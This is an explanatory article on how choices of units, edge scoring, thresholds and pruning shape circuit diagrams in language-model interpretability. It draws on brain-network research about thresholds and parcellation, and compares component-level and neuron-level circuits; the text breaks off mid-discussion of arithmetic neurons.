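# How the Choice of Basic Units Shapes Conclusions in Circuit-Level Interpretability

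## How a circuit diagram is made from a language model

Circuit-level interpretability explains a language model's behaviour by identifying particular parts inside the model and how they influence one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the wider study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The result is usually a diagram, with boxes for the parts and arrows for the influences, that runs from the words of a prompt to the predicted next word. A box is called a unit (or node), an arrow is called an edge, and the small diagram that accounts for one behaviour is called a circuit.

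A language model is a very long sequence of multiplications and additions, with no predefined division into the units of a circuit diagram. The analyst has to decide which operations to group into one unit, how to quantify the influence of one unit on another, and which weak edges to delete. Two competent analysts who decide differently can draw different circuits for the same model doing the same task.

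### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector called an embedding for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately with thousands of neurons. The activation of any of these parts is the value it takes on a given input. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the most likely next token.

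Heads and MLP blocks do not hand results down a chain. Each one reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out its value after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

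$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are whatever the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ added. The heads of one layer work in parallel, so $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself a plain sum with one term per head. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which analysts usually treat as a fixed factor for any one input.)

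Whatever a head writes in layer 2 is still there for layer 20 to read, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that any component can therefore influence any component downstream of it, including ones many layers away. Influence never runs backwards, so drawing a node for every component and an arrow to everything later that can read its output gives a directed acyclic graph, in which the arrows have a direction and never form a loop.

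This full graph exists for every transformer but explains very little, because almost every node connects to almost every other. GPT-2 small, which researchers often study because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. That gives 9,504 edges from a head to a head in a later layer, and including MLP blocks or treating the same head at two token positions as two nodes would add more.

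### Circuits and the tests for them

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's full graph that is responsible for some behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one name as the giver of something. For example, after an opening clause about Mary and John going to a store, the model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called the name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

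Under their definition, a node may be a head, a neuron, an embedding or any other term in the computation. Wang and colleagues chose heads and did not intervene on MLP blocks in their main experiments. In early checks, the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP block except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the later blocks at once. The 26-head circuit therefore describes the attention part of the mechanism and leaves out what the MLP blocks contribute.

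To find out which units matter, researchers mostly rely on activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The analyst makes three runs:

1. a clean run on "The Colosseum is in";
2. a corrupted run on "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris", saving the activations along the way;
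3. a patched run on the clean prompt again, this time overwriting one unit's activation with the value saved from the corrupted run.

If the score for "Rome" falls and the score for "Paris" rises, that unit carried information about the landmark. The analyst then repeats the third run for every other unit of interest.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which units the experiment can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies units that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would identify units that track the language, and might miss all the units that recall the fact.

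Patching also works in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the two directions can give different results. Putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a unit is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore it. Suppose unit C responds only when both A and B are correct. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring only one of them doesn't bring the behaviour back, because the other is still corrupted, so the sufficiency test misses both. If C needs only one of the two, the results reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such redundancy occurs in real models, and Wang and colleagues observed it when they knocked out the name movers and backup heads that had been doing something else took over part of their function.

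The same pair of tests applies to whole circuits. For necessity, the researcher removes the circuit and measures the damage. Removal, or ablation, means replacing the unit's value with zero, with an average or with a value from another input. Wang and colleagues preferred averages, because zero is an arbitrary value and gave them noisy results. Removing any large piece of a network does some harm, though, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set of units of the same size and type:

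$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

If a model scores 90 per cent intact, 81 per cent without the random set and 36 per cent without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (81 − 36) / 90 = 0.5.

To test sufficiency, the researcher instead ablates everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone then reproduces the full model's behavior. A faithful circuit can still describe the model poorly, since it may omit backup components or include components that do nothing for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria, completeness (the circuit contains every node the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no irrelevant nodes), but their own circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

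### Superposition and learned features

Whole heads and MLP blocks are coarse units that take part in many unrelated behaviours. Neurons are much finer, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The most common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", which the network stores as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, so a network that stores 10,000 features must let some of them overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. The network can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from any given input. If this explanation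 is right, the meaningful unit is a direction spread over many neurons, and studying neurons one at a time will mislead. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Shi and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions do not overlap, because those directions may not line up with the neurons.

Researchers therefore try to learn the directions from the model's activations. They freeze the language model and train a small auxiliary network on its activations over a large body of text. The set of directions learned in one training run is called a dictionary. The two main designs are the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the transcoder. In both, each learned feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

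| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | an activation at one place in the model | the input to an MLP block |
| Encode, keeping a few features | $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$ |
| Decode | $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Target | $x$ itself | $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, the block's output |
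| Training loss | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ | $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ |

The function $\sigma$ switches features off. The simplest version sets every negative value to zero, so encoder values of 2.1, −0.4, 0.3 and −1.2 become 2.1, 0, 0.3 and 0. Other versions keep only the $k$ largest values or give each feature its own threshold. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total amount of activation, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and having few active features.

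Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that SAEs and transcoders differ only in their training target. This difference matters for circuits because an SAE represents what is present at one place in the model, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. An analyst can therefore use a transcoder to trace an influence through an MLP block without accounting for the thousands of neurons inside it. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

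A dictionary's size is the number of features it has, which the analyst sets before training. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million features in total.

Ameisen and colleagues used these dictionaries to build what they call an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which represent whatever the dictionaries failed to reconstruct. Its edges are direct linear effects, so the edges into a feature add up to the value that determines whether it activates.

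### One prompt from start to finish

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or goes directly from Dallas to Austin because it memorised something similar in training.

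Lindsey and colleagues started from a CLT with 30 million features and ran the prompt through a version of the model in which those features replace the MLP neurons. Roughly 235 features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges between them. They computed each edge while holding the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the heads attended to "Dallas". Finally, they pruned nodes and edges that contributed little to the output.

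The remaining graph was still too large to read, so the researchers labelled features by looking at the passages of text that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand under names such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the finished diagram, an edge runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The diagram also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which indicates that the model uses both routes.

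Because the diagram describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and made the model output other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". This swap is probably the best evidence for the two-step account, because it measures the real model's output and doesn't depend on any edge in the graph being right. It still depends on the dictionary for what counts as "Texas". Dallas is also a success case, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

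The analysis contains at least seven points at which somebody had to choose.

| Choice | In the Dallas analysis | What else was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Units | learned features | attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons |
| Dictionary type | cross-layer transcoder | SAE, or a separate transcoder for each layer |
| Dictionary size | 30 million features | any other size, down to 300,000 for the same model |
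| Training run | a single dictionary | a second run from another random starting point, or seed |
| Scoring method | direct linear effects, attention held fixed | activation patching, or a faster estimate of it from gradients |
| Data | one prompt | many prompts of the same form |
| Pruning threshold | one cutoff for weak nodes and edges | a looser or stricter cutoff |

Researchers could reasonably make these choices differently. Ameisen and colleagues say that running the rest of their procedure on per-layer transcoders, or even on neurons, could still yield useful findings. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 prompts on the Dallas pattern as its data, half about US states and half about other countries. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds can differ substantially. With only three options at each of the seven points,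 there would be 2,187 ways to draw the Dallas circuit. This count excludes the grouping by hand, which Ameisen and colleagues could not fully replace with any automatic method.

### Comparing two circuits

To say how much a choice matters, researchers need a measure of how far two circuits agree. The usual one is the Jaccard index, the number of members that two sets share divided by the number of members found in either. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Here are three invented circuits for the Dallas prompt, each with five edges:

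| Edge | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | yes | yes | |
| Texas → say Austin | yes | yes | |
| capital → say a capital | yes | | yes |
| say a capital → say Austin | yes | yes | yes |
| Dallas → say Austin | yes | | yes |
| state → say a capital | | yes | yes |
| capital → say Austin | | yes | yes |

Circuits A and B share three of the seven distinct edges found across the two, so their Jaccard index is 3/7, or about 0.43. Both contain the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, so a reader would conclude from either that the model reasons in two steps, despite the low score. Circuits A and C also share three of seven edges and score 0.43, but C omits Texas, and its reader would conclude that the model had memorised the answer. The index counts all edges equally, regardless of which ones the conclusion depends on. It also applies only if the two circuits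 use the same units, or if someone has already matched the units of one to those of the other.

Measured values can be lower still. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same tasks with two different scoring methods, using whole heads and MLP blocks as units, and the results had an average overlap index of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, found with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56. With whole components as units, removing another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as removing its own, but with neurons, removing its own did far more damage. The answer to whether each task has its own circuit was therefore "no" with whole components and "yes" with neurons. Does changing one of the seven choices change only the diagram, or the conclusion too?

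## What brain-network research learned about nodes and thresholds

Neuroscientists faced this question long before anyone mapped circuits in language models. For more than two decades they have described the brain as a graph, with regions as nodes and some measure of connection as edges. Laboratories built these graphs in different ways, and other researchers later measured how much the results from the same scans changed with the method. *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain*, a 2007 review, credits Dodel and colleagues with what was probably the first graph of this kind from functional MRI. Dodel and colleagues noted that the threshold significantly influenced their results.

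### From a scan to a graph

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue (voxels). In most of the studies below, people simply rested in the scanner for several minutes. The researcher then has to:

1. divide the brain into regions (a parcellation) and average the signal within each one;
2. compute the correlation between every pair of regions over the length of the scan;
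3. delete the weak correlations and, in many studies, set the rest to 1, so that an edge is either there or not;
4. compute summary measures of the graph that remains.

The simplest measure is degree, the number of edges a node has. A node with an unusually high degree is a hub. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among its neighbours that also have an edge between them. Path length is the smallest number of edges between two nodes, averaged over all pairs that have a path. Global efficiency averages the inverse of that distance instead, so a pair with no path counts as zero. Small-worldness combines clustering $C$ and path length $L$, and compares both with their values in random graphs that have the same numbers of nodes and edges:

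$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}}$$

A value well above 1 means that nodes cluster far more than chance would produce while paths stay short.

Take five regions with the correlations AB .35, AC .35, AD .32, AE .31, BC .60 and CD .55, and the other four pairs below .30. Two cutoffs give two different graphs:

| | Cutoff .30 | Cutoff .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges kept | AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, CD | BC, CD |
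| Hub | A, with 4 edges | C, with 2 edges |
| Degree of A | 4 | 0 |
| Average clustering | 0.60 | 0 |
| Path length | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| Global efficiency | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Both graphs are correct. Region A has many weak links and region C has a few strong ones, so which one is the hub depends on how strong a link must be to count. The two measures of distance also give opposite results. At the stricter cutoff, A and E have no edges, yet path length gets slightly shorter because it excludes pairs with no path between them. Efficiency counts those pairs as zero, so it drops sharply.

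### The number of regions

Hallquist and Hillary (2018), in *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, reviewed 106 studies of conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and depression. The studies divided the brain into regions using at least 50 distinct parcellations, and their graphs had from 10 to 67,632 nodes. A quarter of the studies used 90 regions, mostly from one popular atlas, and every other scheme appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of studies.

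The studies also defined edges differently. About 77 per cent used ordinary correlations and 10 per cent used partial correlations, which remove whatever two regions share with the rest of the brain. The two methods can identify different hubs in the same data. More than half of the studies did not make clear how they handled negative correlations, which other researchers discarded, made positive or kept. Hallquist and Hillary concluded that pooling results across these studies was virtually impossible. When two studies of the same disease disagreed, the cause could be differences between the patients or in how the graphs were built.

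To show that the choice of method affects the results, researchers have to build the graph several ways from the same data. They have done so with the brain's physical wiring, which they trace with a type of MRI that tracks water moving along nerve fibres. Small-worldness was 1.9 with a standard atlas of roughly 100 regions and 53.6 with 4,000 randomly drawn regions. Both values are above 1, so the brain counts as a small world at either scale, but the measured value rose about 28-fold. Parcellations with the same number of regions gave consistent values for small-worldness, clustering, path length and efficiency, even when their borders differed.

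Part of the rise is arithmetic, because finer parcellations produce sparser graphs, and clustering in a random graph is roughly equal to density, the share of all possible edges that exist. Luppi and Stamatakis (2021), in *Combining network topology and information theory to construct representative brain networks*, report that 19.2 per cent of possible connections exist in the wiring network with 90 regions and only 2.3 per cent with 463. The $C_{\text{rand}}$ in the formula therefore shrinks about eightfold, and $\sigma$ grows even if the brain's own clustering stays the same. The choice of nodes also changes how a threshold compares with the physical wiring. Keeping the strongest 10 per cent of possible connections retains about half as many edges as the wiring has at 90 regions, and more than four times as many at 463.

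Small errors in region borders seem to have a limited effect on some measures. *Spatial Stability of Functional Networks* (2022) tested this by enlarging 30 per cent of the regions into neighbouring ones to make 100 altered parcellations, then recomputing 27 measures. Path length, density and transitivity (a whole-graph measure of clustering) were among the most stable.

This is reassuring about averages over a whole brain, but much less so about circuits, where the claims are usually about particular nodes and edges, such as the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Of the 106 studies in Hallquist and Hillary's review, 73 tested a hypothesis about the whole graph and one tested a hypothesis about an edge. Averages can also hide large changes. Hallquist and Hillary simulated 50 patients and 50 controls, strengthening connections in one subnetwork for the patients and in two others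 for the controls. They found no significant difference in small-worldness at any density they tried, even though the differences within the subnetworks were enormous. Two circuit graphs with matching global statistics could also differ this much in their subgraphs.

### A fixed cutoff or a fixed number of edges

Researchers delete weak correlations in two main ways. With an absolute threshold, they keep every correlation above a set value, such as .30. With a proportional threshold, they keep a set share of the strongest edges, such as the top 15 per cent, so every brain's network has the same density.

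In *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015) scanned 50 men and 50 women and divided each brain into 278 regions. They compared the sexes at about a hundred settings of each type of threshold, and counted the regions where a network measure was significantly higher in men at one threshold but significantly higher in women at another.

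| Measure for each region | Reversals with absolute thresholds | Reversals with proportional thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 76 | 3 |
| Participation (how a region's edges spread across subnetworks) | 68 | 24 |
| Betweenness (share of shortest paths through the region) | 53 | 8 |
| Local efficiency (efficiency among a region's neighbours) | 3 | 2 |
| Degree | 0 | 2 |

With so many tests at the 5 per cent significance level, some reversals are probably due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the gap between 76 and 3.

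Reasonable thresholds also produced conflicting results. In one version of the analysis, path length was greater in women at cutoffs from .24 to .57 and greater in men from .73 to .75 and from .82 to .88. Published studies had used cutoffs from .1 to .8, so two laboratories with the same scans could have reported opposite findings, each with a conventional cutoff. Path length was also one of the measures that hardly changed when the regional borders shifted, so a result that survives one change of method may still fail under another.

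Proportional thresholds look like the better choice because their results reversed only at one or a few extreme settings. But this stability doesn't show which result is right when the two methods disagree. With identical preprocessing, for example, global efficiency was higher in men under absolute thresholds and higher in women under proportional ones.

van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*, found a way for the steadier method to mislead. They compared 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 healthy controls, keeping the strongest 15 per cent of edges in each brain. The patients' graphs had higher global efficiency and somewhat lower clustering, which researchers commonly read as a more random organisation of the brain. But the patients' correlations were also 4.8 per cent weaker overall. To fill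 its quota of edges, a brain with weaker correlations has to accept more of the faint ones, and faint correlations are more likely to be noise. Noise adds edges between arbitrary regions. A few such shortcuts are enough to shorten paths across the whole graph.

When van den Heuvel and colleagues removed the four least connected patients and the four most connected controls, the difference in efficiency disappeared. Removing eight people at random usually left it in place. To check whether losing the sickest patients explained this, they tried removing only controls, and the difference disappeared again. Among 466 healthy people, the 100 with the weakest overall connectivity differed from the 100 with the strongest in the same way that the patients had differed from the controls. Even the two halves of one person's 15-minute scan showed the pattern. These results are strong evidence that the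 procedure can make a difference in strength look like a difference in organisation, although they don't prove that every reported difference arose this way.

A fixed quota has a second fault that doesn't depend on noise. In the five-region example, suppose the correlations BE and DE rise to .45 in patients and nothing else changes. A cutoff of .30 adds those two edges, and A keeps its four. A quota of six edges also adds BE and DE, but it drops the two weakest edges, AD and AE, to make room. Region A's degree falls from 4 to 2, and a researcher might report that the disease disconnects A, although none of A's correlations changed.

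Hallquist and Hillary call this problem "whack-a-node". They simulated 50 patients and 50 controls a hundred times over, strengthening the connections of three random regions in the patients and weakening those of three others by too little to be statistically significant. The average *t* statistics for the difference in degree (beyond about ±2 counts as significant) were:

| Method | Strengthened regions | Slightly weakened regions | Unchanged regions |
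|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional threshold | 12.4 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Absolute threshold | 6.4 | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Regions with no change stayed near zero, so a full-sized network is less prone to false results than a five-node toy network. But the quota still made a negligible weakening look like a solid finding. Adding density as a statistical control to the absolute threshold brought the false result back at −6.6, because this control again forces the groups to have equal average degree.

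### Ranges, null models and many pipelines

As a precaution, more than half of the studies in Hallquist and Hillary's review repeated the analysis over a range of thresholds. This would expose the reversals that Garrison and colleagues found if the range is wide enough, but it can't expose an error that occurs at every threshold. The whack-a-node effect appeared at every density in the simulation, and van den Heuvel and colleagues saw the effect of overall connectivity at almost every density from 1 to 35 per cent. Averaging over the range could even make such an error worse.

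Another precaution is to keep all the edges and weight them by strength. In Hallquist and Hillary's simulation, the weighted analysis detected the strengthened regions and showed no significant difference in the weakened ones. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that weighting reduced the effect of overall connectivity but did not remove it.

A null model estimates how large a result would be if the structure of interest were absent. The researcher generates many random versions of the data that keep some properties and scramble the rest, computes the same measure on each, and checks whether the real value stands out. The small-worldness formula already includes a null model, the random graphs that supply $C_{\text{rand}}$ and $L_{\text{rand}}$. The hard part is deciding which properties to keep. In the schizophrenia data, an ordinary null that shuffled who counted as a patient gave a *p*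 value of .015 for the difference in efficiency. When van den Heuvel and colleagues also required each shuffled pair of groups to keep the original 4.8 per cent gap in connectivity, the *p* value rose to .46. A difference in clustering in people with ADHD remained significant under the stricter null (*p* = .02). But if an illness both weakens connections and reorganises them, matching on strength may also remove part of the real effect.

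Luppi and Stamatakis compared many complete procedures for building brain graphs on the same 100 people. They used nine parcellations, at three scales of about 100, 200 and 400 regions, and 48 ways of defining edges, including 12 rules for deleting weak ones. To compare graphs with different nodes, they counted how many nodes lay one step, two steps and so on from each node, and measured how much these distributions diverged between two graphs. They called a procedure representative if its graphs diverged little, on average, from the graphs other procedures produced for the same brain. The most representative procedures combined parcellations of about 200 regions with a rule that keeps an average of three edges per region.

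That is useful advice for someone who has to pick one procedure, but a representative procedure isn't necessarily correct. A procedure scores well by resembling the others in the pool, and a different pool might have a different winner. The margins were also modest, with scores for unweighted wiring networks running from about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean a graph identical to all the rest. Unlike the Jaccard index, the measure can compare circuits without matching their units. But it also ignores which node is which, so two circuits of the same shape would count as identical even if one ran through "Texas" and the other through something unrelated.

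### A graph contract for transformers

*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes to bring this discipline into interpretability. It asks researchers to state a "graph contract" before they report any property of a transformer's graph. The contract names:

- the components that serve as nodes;
- the rule that turns effects into edges, including what happens to negative effects and to the direction of influence;
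- the set of prompts;
- the null model;
- the behaviour that the graph should help to predict.

Without such a contract, the paper argues, a statement that a transformer is modular or has hubs mainly reports the researcher's preprocessing.

The null model needs particular care in a transformer, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the first layer can send edges to 132 later heads, and a head in the eleventh layer to only 12. Keeping a random 5 per cent of the edges leaves a first-layer head with 6.6 outgoing edges on average and an eleventh-layer head with 0.6, so early heads would look like hubs even in a model that had learned nothing. If the null shuffled edges without regard to layers, researchers would mistake this effect for a discovery about the early heads. *A Path Already Walked* therefore recommends nulls that preserve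 the order of layers as well as the density and each node's degree.

The paper also works out one possible edge score, which it presents as a cheap local stand-in for intervention. For an upstream part $a$ and a downstream part $b$, it averages over prompts $x$ the squared size of the derivatives of $b$'s activation with respect to $a$'s:

$$EC_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert J_{ba}(x) \rVert_F^2$$

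Here $J_{ba}$ is the table of those derivatives. Squaring discards the sign, so a part that excites $b$ and a part that suppresses it can receive the same score. The derivative also describes only the effect of tiny changes. If $b$ switches on when $a$ exceeds 1, and $a$ is currently 0.9, the score is zero, even though patching $a$ up to 3 would switch $b$ on.

*A Path Already Walked* then lists eight hypotheses and the conditions under which each would fail. One is that highly connected heads, neurons or features form a "rich club", meaning that they link to one another more than chance predicts. It fails if a null model with the same degrees shows just as much linking, or if the club overlaps no more than chance predicts with the components that a separate test finds important. In the suggested first protocol, heads are the nodes and patching effects are the edges. The researcher fixes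 the graph's density before computing anything, and the graph has to predict held-out patching results better than a simple count of components does.

The paper reports no transformer experiments, so all of this is a proposal. The contract still seems worth adopting, because it takes only a paragraph to write and would let a reader see why two circuits differ. The case for using the brain measures themselves is weaker, because most of them summarise a whole graph and circuit researchers usually want to know about specific parts.

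### Where the comparison fails

The comparison between brains and transformers has limits, partly because transformers are easier to study in some ways. A brain scan gives a blurred and noisy record of a small part of the brain's activity, whereas a researcher can record every activation in an open model and rerun the same prompt as often as necessary. A correlation between brain regions A and B may exist only because C drives both, and a researcher cannot check this directly from a resting scan. In a model, the researcher can patch C and see whether B still follows A. Circuit edges are usually directed estimates of such effects rather than correlations. Researchers can also run a circuit alone and measure its faithfulness to the full model, an independent test that has no equivalent for a network drawn from a resting brain.

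These differences affect which warnings carry over to model circuits. The fault that van den Heuvel and colleagues found depends on weak correlations being unreliable, which happens because a scan has a limited number of time points. In a model, a weak edge on a single prompt is usually a small effect rather than a false one, although an approximate score can still get it wrong. The whack-a-node problem can occur without noise because it comes from fixing the number of edges, so it could arise whenever someone prunes two model circuits to the same number of edges and compares them.

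Even with full access to a model, researchers still have to choose what to count as a node. The first benchmark that *A Path Already Walked* suggests would cover two or three model families and two ways of scoring edges, but only one kind of node. It could show that a result depends on how edges are scored, but not whether the result holds when the nodes are neurons instead of attention heads.

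## Whole components or single neurons as nodes

Li and Subramani built every circuit twice, once from whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once from single MLP neurons, keeping the models, tasks and tests the same. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, used only whole components and reported that circuits "turn out not to be task-specific". The later version added neuron circuits, most of which were task-specific.

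### The experiment

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the two-name sentences that Wang and colleagues studied (IOI, for indirect object identification), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B.

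For each task, Li and Subramani scored every node on 1,000 examples. Patching more than 200,000 neurons one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a node's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

$$\text{score}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

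Here $a_c(x)$ is the activation of node $c$ on the clean prompt, $a_c(x')$ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer. The estimate is inaccurate wherever the slope is near zero on the clean prompt. The main method in the study, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the slope over five blends of the two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

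The circuit $C_i$ for example $i$ consisted of the 10 per cent of nodes with the largest absolute scores. The task circuit $S$ contained every node that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. Li and Subramani then asked whether the task circuit was consistent (the same nodes recur across examples) and specific (the nodes matter more for this task than for others). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a related idea, the consistency of a model's circuit across the subtasks of one task.

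They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they removed each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

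$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 90 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 60 points on average. The gap is then 30 points. A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit damages addition as much, on average, as removing the addition circuit. The paper also computes the necessity of each circuit.

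### Opposite results from the same models

| Measure (EAP-IG) | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A researcher who studied the component circuits would conclude that the model does each task the same way every time, using machinery it also needs for every other task, but the neuron circuits would lead the same researcher to conclude that each task has its own machinery, which changes from one example to the next. Necessity is about the same in both columns, so a researcher who ran only the usual necessity test would have missed the difference.

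The result held when Li and Subramani replaced removed nodes with average activations instead of setting them to zero. The gap was then 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

Unlike the component circuits, the neuron circuits cover only MLP blocks, so removing one leaves every attention head in place. The change of unit therefore also changed which parts of the model the researchers could remove. A further test on Gemma 2 2B helps with this problem by removing features from the residual stream, which includes the attention heads' outputs. The researchers used published SAEs with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each layer. They kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors fixed, so removing a feature changed nothing else at that point in the model.

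| Gemma 2 2B | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes available | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Mean reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The features behaved much like neurons, although the feature circuits had about a tenth as many nodes. The lack of attention heads in the neuron circuits therefore probably doesn't explain their specificity. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where 41 per cent of an example's features belonged to the task circuit, compared with 4 per cent of its neurons. For the other tasks, the dictionary did little to combine the stability of components with the specificity of neurons.

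IOI was an exception. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so by this measure the circuit was neither necessary nor specific. Likewise, Gemma 2 2B still completed every sentence correctly after the researchers removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. But when they removed each example's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability was less than a hundred-thousandth of what it had been. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ from sentence to sentence.

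This exposes a weakness in the definition of a task circuit. A rule that keeps only nodes found in at least half the examples will discard a mechanism whose parts depend on the particular name, number or fact. If few neurons are reused across examples, the model could be doing the task in many unrelated ways, or it could be applying one method to different content.

### Why a coarse node hides the difference

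In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside the MLP blocks that do arithmetic in Llama3-8B. They first found a circuit of whole components for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, made up of most of the MLP blocks and a few attention heads. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations.

They then patched individual neurons in the middle and late MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Many of these respond to simple numerical patterns. One activates strongly on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. It contributes to "226 − 68 =", where the answer is 158, but would contribute little to "900 − 100 =". Many such neurons each raise the correct answer's score a little.

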